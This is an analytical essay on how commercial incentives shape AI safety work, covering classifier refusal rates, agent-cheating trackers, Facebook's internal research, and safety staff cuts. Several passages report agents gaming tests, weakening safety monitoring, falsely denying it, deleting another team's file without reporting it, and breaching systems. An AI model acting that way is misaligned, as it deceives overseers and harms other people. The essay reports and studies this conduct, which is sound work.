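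*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that was hard to trick but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for any company to sell. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a further redesign of the system.

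| Version | Subjects covered | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 440,000 |
| Improved version | The same | About 17,400 |
| Improved version, narrower rules | Chemical weapons | 3,800 more than without the classifiers |
| 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 500 |

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers for chemical weapons blocked 95% of attempts to trick the model, compared with 14% for the model alone, but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds only about 1%. Much of the saving comes from screening in two steps, in which a very small program reads signals the model already produces while writing an answer and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

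The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but it measured the two rates differently. The first came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, a version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the redesign itself seems to have cut refusals by about a third. All these figures come from Anthropic's own staff.

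A classifier that barely reduces one model's usefulness can also greatly reduce the next one's. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. It had no classifier precise enough to separate such help from ordinary biology, so it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to an older model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

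In August, Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85% by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional drug developers can't rely on it. But the crude filter let Anthropic sell the model for everything else in the meantime, which is a strong commercial reason to invest in filters.

Customers' complaints mostly push companies to loosen filters, however. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about blocked harmless requests and sessions that stopped midway. Customers are unlikely to complain about a missing filter. That may be one reason Anthropic took so long to notice that its bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, which Constantin also reported.

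A filter can protect the company's business as well as the public. Anthropic's Fable 5 limited its help to people developing frontier language models, and Anthropic did not show users when the limits applied. Anthropic argued that the limits avoided speeding up those most willing to break its terms. After an outcry, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible, and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff".

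### What customers want from agents

Businesses increasingly let AI agents work unsupervised, so they have good reason to care whether an agent did the task. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent can write software that passes its tests but doesn't work, which wastes the customer's money.

Since December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has given the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another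 team was using and finished without reporting it.

These rates show what developers have achieved and are only indirect evidence of what customers will pay for. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") reports that Gray Swan built the tracker partly to help businesses judge the risks of using a particular model. Professional customers, however, often want less restrictive filters. Anthropic now has a program that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

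AI models that cheat less would be safer and more useful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA also describes an August study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

There is still a lot to fix. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

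Customers mainly push for fixes to cheating that they notice and that hurts them. An agent that wins a contract for its user by reading a competitor's private files harms the competitor, and the user might prefer not to know. A developer could also accidentally train a model to hide its cheating better, and to customers this would look much like a reduction in cheating.

### Whether useful safety work speeds up the race

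Safety research that improves products also brings in revenue and investment, so it may lead to dangerous models sooner. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, responded to this criticism in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He stood by the work. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well.

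One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He or she guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Another commenter argued that someone would have built RLHF anyway, because John Schulman's team, which created ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and would probably have found the same method or one just as good.

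The claim about a race is well supported, since Google and Microsoft hurried to launch Bard and Bing Chat after ChatGPT's success. A technique that began as safety research therefore probably helped create the pressure that weakened release reviews.

The argument that commercial teams would have developed RLHF anyway is also strong, but it implies that safety researchers deserve little credit for better-behaved chatbots as well as little blame for the race. If so, they would add most by working on problems that customers won't pay to solve. Delaney and colleagues expect three such subjects to progress slowly without outside support: experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models, the risks of several AI systems interacting, and new designs that are safe from the start.

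### Safety scores that track general ability

Christiano also warned against vaguely equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested a similar concern about safety benchmarks. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can advertise ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical technique that finds the main way in which the models differ reduced these scores to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared two rankings of the same models:

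Capabilities correlation = agreement between the ranking by capability score and the ranking by safety score

A value of 100% means that the rankings are identical. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated far more strongly with the combined capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 multi-part conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two anonymous models. The individual capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench behaved much like another test of ability. This comparison slightly exaggerates MT-Bench's link to ability, because a combined score usually correlates more strongly with any test than single tests do with each other.

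When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a rising score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety. This matters especially for commercially useful research, because customers want both helpfulness and ability and have little reason to separate them. The benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may really be better at doing what people want.

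In 2025 several of the same researchers helped create MASK, the benchmark behind xAI's abandoned limit on dishonesty. It measures whether a model lies separately from whether it knows the truth. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest, so a developer can't expect a good MASK score just from building a bigger model. Comparing Gray Swan's cheating rates with model capability in the same way could show whether the best models cheat less because their developers worked on it or mainly because they are more capable.

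### When ethics was product quality

Responsible-AI staff had already tried presenting their work as a way to improve products. Some interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* deliberately used the language and metrics of product teams to avoid arguments about the underlying moral question. Others sincerely thought that an ethical product was one that worked as intended. Several product managers thought that investing too little in ethics hindered innovation, because it left them with no safe way to release a usable model.

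This approach won support for reducing false statements and abusive language in chatbots, because both put off business customers. Staff at social media companies looked for ways to treat users more equally that would also keep people on the platform. The approach worked best for problems that affected large groups of users. When product teams acted on their own, they tended to choose quick patches over repairs to the data or the model. One company rushed out a list of blocked words and topics before demonstrating new products, and the list broke other systems.

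Alignment has a stronger commercial case than fairness did. A biased hiring tool may work well for the employer who bought it, while an agent that ignores instructions fails the customer directly. But the same narrowing could happen, because customers' approval is an imperfect guide to good behavior. Delaney and colleagues point out that chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. Only three of the 80 papers they counted were mainly about honesty.

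### Which work survived

RLHF and filters have done well. But within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods they could use immediately over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. The speculative methods are meant to help people supervise an AI whose work they can't fully understand. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the same problem, though the lack of a product was probably not the only reason OpenAI disbanded it.

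Some safety research has become commercially useful since then. None of the 80 papers dealt mainly with controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust, but OpenAI uses a good deal of computing power to monitor its own models now that agents can damage the company's systems and reputation.

Evaluations that could stop a release have survived too, partly because laws and frameworks call for them. Companies have been much more willing to drop the consequences of failing them, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment and Meta did with its ban on releasing high-risk models. Both kept testing for danger but gave themselves more room to release a dangerous model with safeguards.

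That may be a reasonable tradeoff when a filter works, as it could for many requests about weapons. It is much less reassuring if the danger comes from the model's own goals, because there may be no suspicious request to block. Customers would probably have complained about GPT-6.1 Astra, but not about a model that served them well and deceived only its developer.

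## Internal research on harms and its disclosure

Customers press a company to fix faults that annoy them, but they rarely ask it to study whether its product harms them or society. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, funded a lot of this research anyway. Its executives rejected or weakened many of the changes its researchers proposed. An employee then gave internal documents to the press, and in 2026 Meta researchers testified in court.

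### What Facebook's researchers proposed

In 2017 Facebook set up "integrity teams" to deal with false news, spam and fake accounts. A task force called Common Ground worked on polarization. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes this work, based on internal documents and interviews.

In 2016 a Facebook researcher found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. According to the researcher's presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendation tools. The Journal did not publish the method behind these figures, so they are hard to assess, but other employees said the problem went beyond Germany.

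The integrity teams traced much of the bad behavior to a small number of very partisan users. Facebook ranked posts by engagement, which combines time spent, likes, shares and comments, so a person who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than one who reacted to 15. Some of the most active accounts ran for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the integrity team for the news feed, pushed for a fix called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored.

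Facebook's Common Ground team suggested moving heated arguments into temporary subgroups and recommending a wider range of groups to users. In 2018 it warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" because they could lower engagement. The same year, Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts that people interacted with more. According to Fortune (2021), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, said this change made the network more divisive.

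### How executives decided

Every significant ranking change made for integrity reasons needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments couldn't agree, the question went to Mark Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, thought it a reasonable check on engineers who might let their politics influence the platform.

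Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, resisted several proposals. Facebook had found more accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even a measure against clickbait reduced conservatives' reach more. According to people who heard him, Kaplan also objected that Sparing Sharing could hurt a Girl Scout troop that eagerly shared posts to sell cookies. Kaplan told the Journal that he didn't remember the example and had wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked staff not to bring him something like that again.

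Some of Kaplan's caution was reasonable, since a company should hesitate before changing the political reach of millions of people. But a proposal to reduce harm had to satisfy five groups of managers, while leaving the ranking unchanged required no approval.

The work also depended on the support of Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Cox left a few months after a reorganization in September 2018, the remaining staff lost their senior advocate, and Common Ground disbanded.

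Facebook's Civic Integrity team had roughly 300 people working on elections and on politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dispersed them into a larger organization, Heath reported for The Information. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge, denied that Facebook had disbanded the team and said the company had integrated it, much as OpenAI said of its Preparedness team in 2026. Haugen, who had worked on Civic Integrity, concluded that Facebook had disbanded it. She contacted Horwitz that same day, she later told him in a conversation that Tech Policy Press published.

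Haugen also accused Facebook of switching off its election safeguards too early and so contributing to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook replied in a memo that it had rolled back emergency measures only when its data pointed to more normal conditions. It kept some through February and made others permanent, including a halt to recommending political groups. That halt addressed much the same problem Facebook's researcher had described more than four years earlier.

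### The Facebook Files

Before leaving in May 2021, Haugen collected documents from an internal forum open to all employees. She gave copies to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Journal, which began publishing its "Facebook Files" series that September. The research on teenagers and Instagram drew the most attention, but the headline figures were less certain than they appeared.

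| Reported finding | Who answered | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram worsens body image for one in three teenage girls | Fewer than 150 girls in six countries, all of whom had already reported body-image problems | 22% said Instagram helped, and 45.5% said it made no difference |
| 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram | 16 of more than 2,500 teenagers surveyed | The survey recorded their opinions and could not test the cause |
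| Teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression | 40 teenagers in focus groups, who already struggled with problems such as low self-esteem | The same teenagers said Instagram's overall effect on them was positive |

The first finding therefore comes from about 50 girls at most. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) replied for the company that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Facebook also released the slides with critical notes, as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, and called its own researchers' causal wording "myopic".

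Outside researchers broadly agreed about the limits. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) quotes the psychologist Candice Odgers, who said most teenagers will blame social media if asked, while studies with objective measures find very little connection. In an earlier, nationally representative survey by the independent researcher Vicky Rideout, 43% said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its funders and that the reporter's husband worked there, but the small samples in Facebook's research are documented.

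The leaked surveys are weak evidence that Instagram harms girls in general, but much stronger evidence that employees suspected harm and told their colleagues. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Facebook had withheld such information when he and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked for it. He compared the company to the tobacco industry, which he had sued as Connecticut's attorney general. Rideout thought the comparison was a distraction because the evidence of harm was far weaker and social media can also do good. Both could be right, because a company can mislead people about inconclusive research.

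### From the leak to the courts

In October 2021 Facebook restricted who could read internal discussions of subjects such as platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. It told staff that leaks hurt the teams' effectiveness and morale. Some researchers also learned that more managers would have to approve their projects, and that they should separate what their data supported from their opinions. Separating the two is good scientific practice, but it also makes a document less useful to someone suing the company.

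Critics accuse Meta of stopping research too. A court filing made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work. Reuters reported that Meta called the method flawed. It may have been, since people who know they have quit may expect to feel better, but that would also have been a reason to run a better study. Earlier that fall, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

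Several cases reached juries in 2026. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) recounts New Mexico's argument that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March, and a judge added $567 million in August. Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for one young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded $6 million. The companies said they would appeal.

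The largest trial against Meta, on behalf of four states, opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, has accused the company of ignoring internal research on harm (Gulf Times, *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm*, 2026). He testified that its culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Jurors also heard from current and former employees who had researched users' experiences (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). Meta settled just after Instagram's chief executive took the stand, the Daily Journal reported.

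The settlement of August 26 is genuine, and it has taken effect, because the court entered the judgment, according to PPC Land (2026). The reported totals differ:

- The Straits Times' *Meta reaches $21.2b settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) gives a maximum of $16.68 billion in US dollars. It lists another $459.3 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica.
- Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, give up to $17.1 billion, which is probably the sum of those two amounts.
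- Scientific American reports about $12.7 billion in firm payments and $5.3 billion in conditional ones, or $18 billion in all.

The conditional part of the money depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and payments. Meta will pay over ten years, so the unconditional part is roughly 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. Meta denied wrongdoing.

Meta also has to limit teenagers to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and to hide like counts from them. Facebook had tested hiding like counts from viewers in 2019. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that the judgment also forbids misleading statements about safety features. An independent auditor will see raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix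 that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so the public may learn less from the auditor than it did from Haugen.

Meta and other platforms still face more than 1,000 suits from school districts. A Los Angeles school board member told Stocktonia that the settlement helps build an "evidentiary record" for the district's own case.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

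Suppose two companies' products cause the same harm. One company studied the harm and has a slide describing it, while the other never looked. A lawyer suing the first can show the jury the slide, but a lawyer suing the second has to prove without internal evidence that the company should have known. Punitive damages also tend to depend on what a company knew. Companies might reasonably conclude that they should study harms less, run research through lawyers to keep it confidential, or write less down. Company lawyers had resisted audits of AI systems for the same reason.

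Under US children's privacy law, for example, a service for the general public usually breaks the law only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so checking users' ages gives the company the knowledge that makes the law's duties apply. The states accused Meta of collecting data from users it knew were children. Under the settlement, Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults, so it will lose much of the legal protection that comes from not knowing users' ages.

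A company can be liable even for harms it did not know about. In many negligence and product liability cases, a court asks what a careful manufacturer would have discovered, so a failure to test can itself be the fault. Courts can also treat a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors have their own duty to oversee the company. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety.

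These rules work best against a company that ignored an obvious danger. They do much less about one that runs fewer exploratory studies, because it is hard to show what an unrun study would have found. The legal incentive to know less therefore probably does the most damage to early, uncertain research, where a new kind of harm would first appear.

Facebook was especially vulnerable to disclosure because its researchers could document problems but could not get them fixed. Each rejected proposal left a record of a danger and of a remedy the company had turned down. A company that acts on its researchers' findings has much less to fear if they become public, which gives it a self-interested reason to grant safety staff real authority.

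### Dismissals and resignations

A company also affects what outsiders learn by deciding which researchers to keep. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. VentureBeat reported that Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying, and that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Gebru later said that ethics work in companies was not possible without strong labor and whistleblower protection laws, while Mitchell still thought it could succeed.

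OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 followed a similar pattern. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

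In both disputes the company cited its rules and the researchers cited the content of their work, and outsiders could not see enough to judge who was right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, particularly when an evaluator has deep access to its security systems. If the three shared material they had no right to share, firing them may have been justified. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what they did wrong, so their former colleagues may have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator. The three said they feared this effect, which would make outside reviews less informative even if OpenAI was right about the facts.

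Google objected to a paper written for the public, and the objection made the paper famous. The OpenAI dispute was about private communication with a reviewer, so any loss of candor would be much harder to notice.

Some researchers have left by choice. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

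A resignation gives outsiders a well-informed warning but, unlike Haugen's documents, no evidence they can check. Coxon's warning about extinction added little to what Anthropic's chief executive says publicly, though the criticism of Anthropic's conduct was more pointed. Robinson's departure matters more for disclosure, because OpenAI lost the person in charge of telling the public about its models' risks.

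### Why frontier companies publish bad news

Frontier companies disclose much more than Facebook did. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Facebook's researchers wrote just as bluntly in 2018, but the public read their work only because it was leaked.

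Several reasons probably contribute:

- Most of the findings concern models under test or in internal use, so there are few injured people to sue. Facebook's research concerned a product that hundreds of millions of people were already using.
- A dangerous model is also an impressive one. Telling the world that a model can break into well-protected systems advertises its ability, whereas nobody wants to buy a worse body image.
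- Fixing the problem often helps the business. Customers want agents that obey instructions, but Sparing Sharing threatened the engagement that Facebook sold to advertisers.
- Many leaders and researchers believe that the risks are serious and that other developers need to know about them. Some also want regulation, and evidence of danger supports their case.
- Some incidents would come out anyway, because the victim is another organization. California's law also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

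The last two reasons are more reassuring than the others because they would still apply if the news hurt the company commercially. OpenAI has a weaker record of disclosing harm to outsiders. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. Most of the 19 published cases also dated from May or June. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the public can't tell how many it has left out.

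### Whether the candor will last

Lawsuits are the more familiar threat. If an agent causes serious damage, the victim's lawyers will read the developer's old system cards to find out whether the developer had seen the behavior before. Anthropic has already acknowledged that its system cards described the tendencies behind its 2026 security incidents. Such an admission helps other developers learn, but in a lawsuit it would look like evidence that the company knew of the problem, much as Facebook's slides did.

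Research on chatbot users is the closest parallel to the Instagram studies, because it concerns possible harm to customers from a popular product. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI published the estimate even though the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were already suing it. The disclosure is encouraging, but the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes these users worse, and a study finding that it does would be much harder to publish.

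Stock-market rules have begun to apply too, because Anthropic listed its shares in November and OpenAI is preparing to do the same. American securities law forbids statements that mislead investors about important facts, though it doesn't require a company to publish every bad test result. A listed company normally has four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once it judges the incident material. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who accused it of hiding a flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+.

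A listed company therefore has good reason to disclose a large, definite problem. It has less reason to disclose an ambiguous finding, because publishing it may lower the share price and keeping quiet is often legal. Lawyers will probably review safety documents more closely, and vague wording is legally safer than a frank guess. Anthropic's August risk report listed ways in which its own assessment could be wrong, a passage that a cautious lawyer would cut. The company's next risk report will probably be its first as a listed company, so it is worth checking whether that report includes a similar list.

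## Layoffs and the prospect of a downturn

A company short of money may lay off the staff who study its risks. Technology companies cut many responsible-AI jobs in 2022 and 2023, and the work they kept is a fair guide to which safety work a frontier company would protect if its revenue fell.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Bove. Responsible-AI staff made up a tiny part of that total.

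| Company | Team | Size | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Disbanded it in September 2022 and moved most members to product teams |
| Twitter | Ethical AI | Not reported | Cut it less than a week after Elon Musk took over in fall 2022 |
| Microsoft | Ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, about seven after October 2022 | Eliminated it on March 6, 2023 |
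| Amazon | Ethical AI at Twitch, its streaming service | Not reported | Laid the unit off in March 2023 |
| Google | Various responsible-AI jobs | Not reported | Disputed the report that it had cut them |

Microsoft's team is the best documented. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes engineers, designers and philosophers who helped product teams foresee harm, partly through a role-playing game. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in the company. One employee asked John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, to reconsider. He refused because the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers had not changed. He said the team would not go away, but about five months later he told the remaining members on a video call that the team was closing.

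Microsoft was not short of money when it laid off 10,000 people that winter, less than 5% of its workforce. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Microsoft cut the ethics team because its priorities had changed, and the layoffs mainly affected the timing.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI but cut some of the people who turned its formal policy into practice, which is how decoupling starts. A former member of the ethics team told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's job was to show them how. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles over six years, including in product teams, and told Bove that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI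 ethics.

An office that writes rules produces work that customers, regulators and journalists can see, and it seldom delays a particular product. The ethics team worked on particular products and sometimes asked for changes, which could cause delays. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly, and suggested blocking the artists' names in users' requests. Employees say Microsoft never did this, while Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

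Money was probably a bigger factor at Twitter, where Musk laid off thousands of people. But the ethics team knew before the takeover that he meant to eliminate it, and it hurried to publish months of research while it still could. Executives can also use general layoffs as cover to close teams they never wanted.

### The record since 2023

The closest later parallel is trust and safety work at online platforms. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft and weaker rules on hate speech. But employees at a professional conference said their own jobs had mostly stayed the same. New laws had forced their companies to pay attention to child safety, so they were busy checking users' ages and building systems to detect adults who groom children.

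The article attributes part of the decline to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to undergo risk audits. Companies focused on complying in Europe and relaxed their efforts in the United States, where the law requires much less. Legal duties seem to have protected the work they covered but done little for the rest. Political pressure from American conservatives also contributed, so the cuts since 2023 are weak evidence about the effect of financial pressure alone.

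There seems to be no clear public case of a frontier developer cutting its catastrophic-risk staff to save money. OpenAI's changes to its safety teams were reorganizations during rapid growth. Investors have given the leading developers so much money that they have hardly had to consider such cuts. The best evidence of what happens when companies do have to consider them comes from studies of older industries.

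### Money and safety in other industries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched American government records of workplace injuries to the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009, with 43,721 yearly observations of individual workplaces. They could compare each workplace that appeared more than once with itself over time, which rules out the possibility that indebted companies simply own more dangerous factories.

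When a company's ratio of debt to assets was 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work. The increase was larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries. But some other factor might lead a struggling company both to borrow more and to have more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

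| Event | Companies it affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One-time tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit freeze of 2007–2008 | Companies with a lot of debt about to fall due | 11.9% more |
| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

Each estimate compares affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and is for a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, or about 15% of a company's assets. The figures are percentages of the average injury rate, as the paper's calculations show, although they are labeled percentage points in its introduction. None of the three tests is strong alone. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, and in the credit freeze test the two groups were already following different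 trends before the freeze. Still, three unrelated events are unlikely to produce results in the same direction by chance.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. Bad management could explain both the injuries and the lower value, but the result suggests that companies short of cash cut safety spending even when it would have paid for itself. The benefits of safety spending arrive slowly, and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify the expense to investors. Both problems are more severe for frontier safety research.

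Airlines are a closer match for rare disasters. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate is barely distinguishable from chance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average.

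The link between profit margins and safety was strongest for the smaller airlines and disappeared for the largest. Accidents were too rare to make this difference certain, but it was clear in reports of less serious incidents. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have constrained them more tightly. Frontier developers resemble the large airlines in their access to money, but they have no regulator with inspectors like the aviation agency's. A developer that lost its investors would therefore have more freedom to cut back on safety than a large airline did.

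However, Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a Brigham Young University summary. For every 10% that results departed from an airline's profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely close to the goal, where a small saving might determine whether the airline reached it. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety for this reason.

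If that holds for AI companies, an ordinary quarter when a listed company is just short of its forecast could be riskier than a crisis. Lenders can add pressure too. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained control, apparently because the lenders pushed for lower costs.

### How exposed frontier companies are

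OpenAI is under more financial pressure than Anthropic. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its target. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the price. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, while The Next Web gave an adjusted figure of $10.9 billion.

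A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at this year's rate of spending, so the company does not need to make emergency cuts now. But it plans to go public in 2027, which gives it a strong reason to show investors better numbers before then. Madsen's evidence suggests that a company trying to reach a target it is close to meeting deserves some attention.

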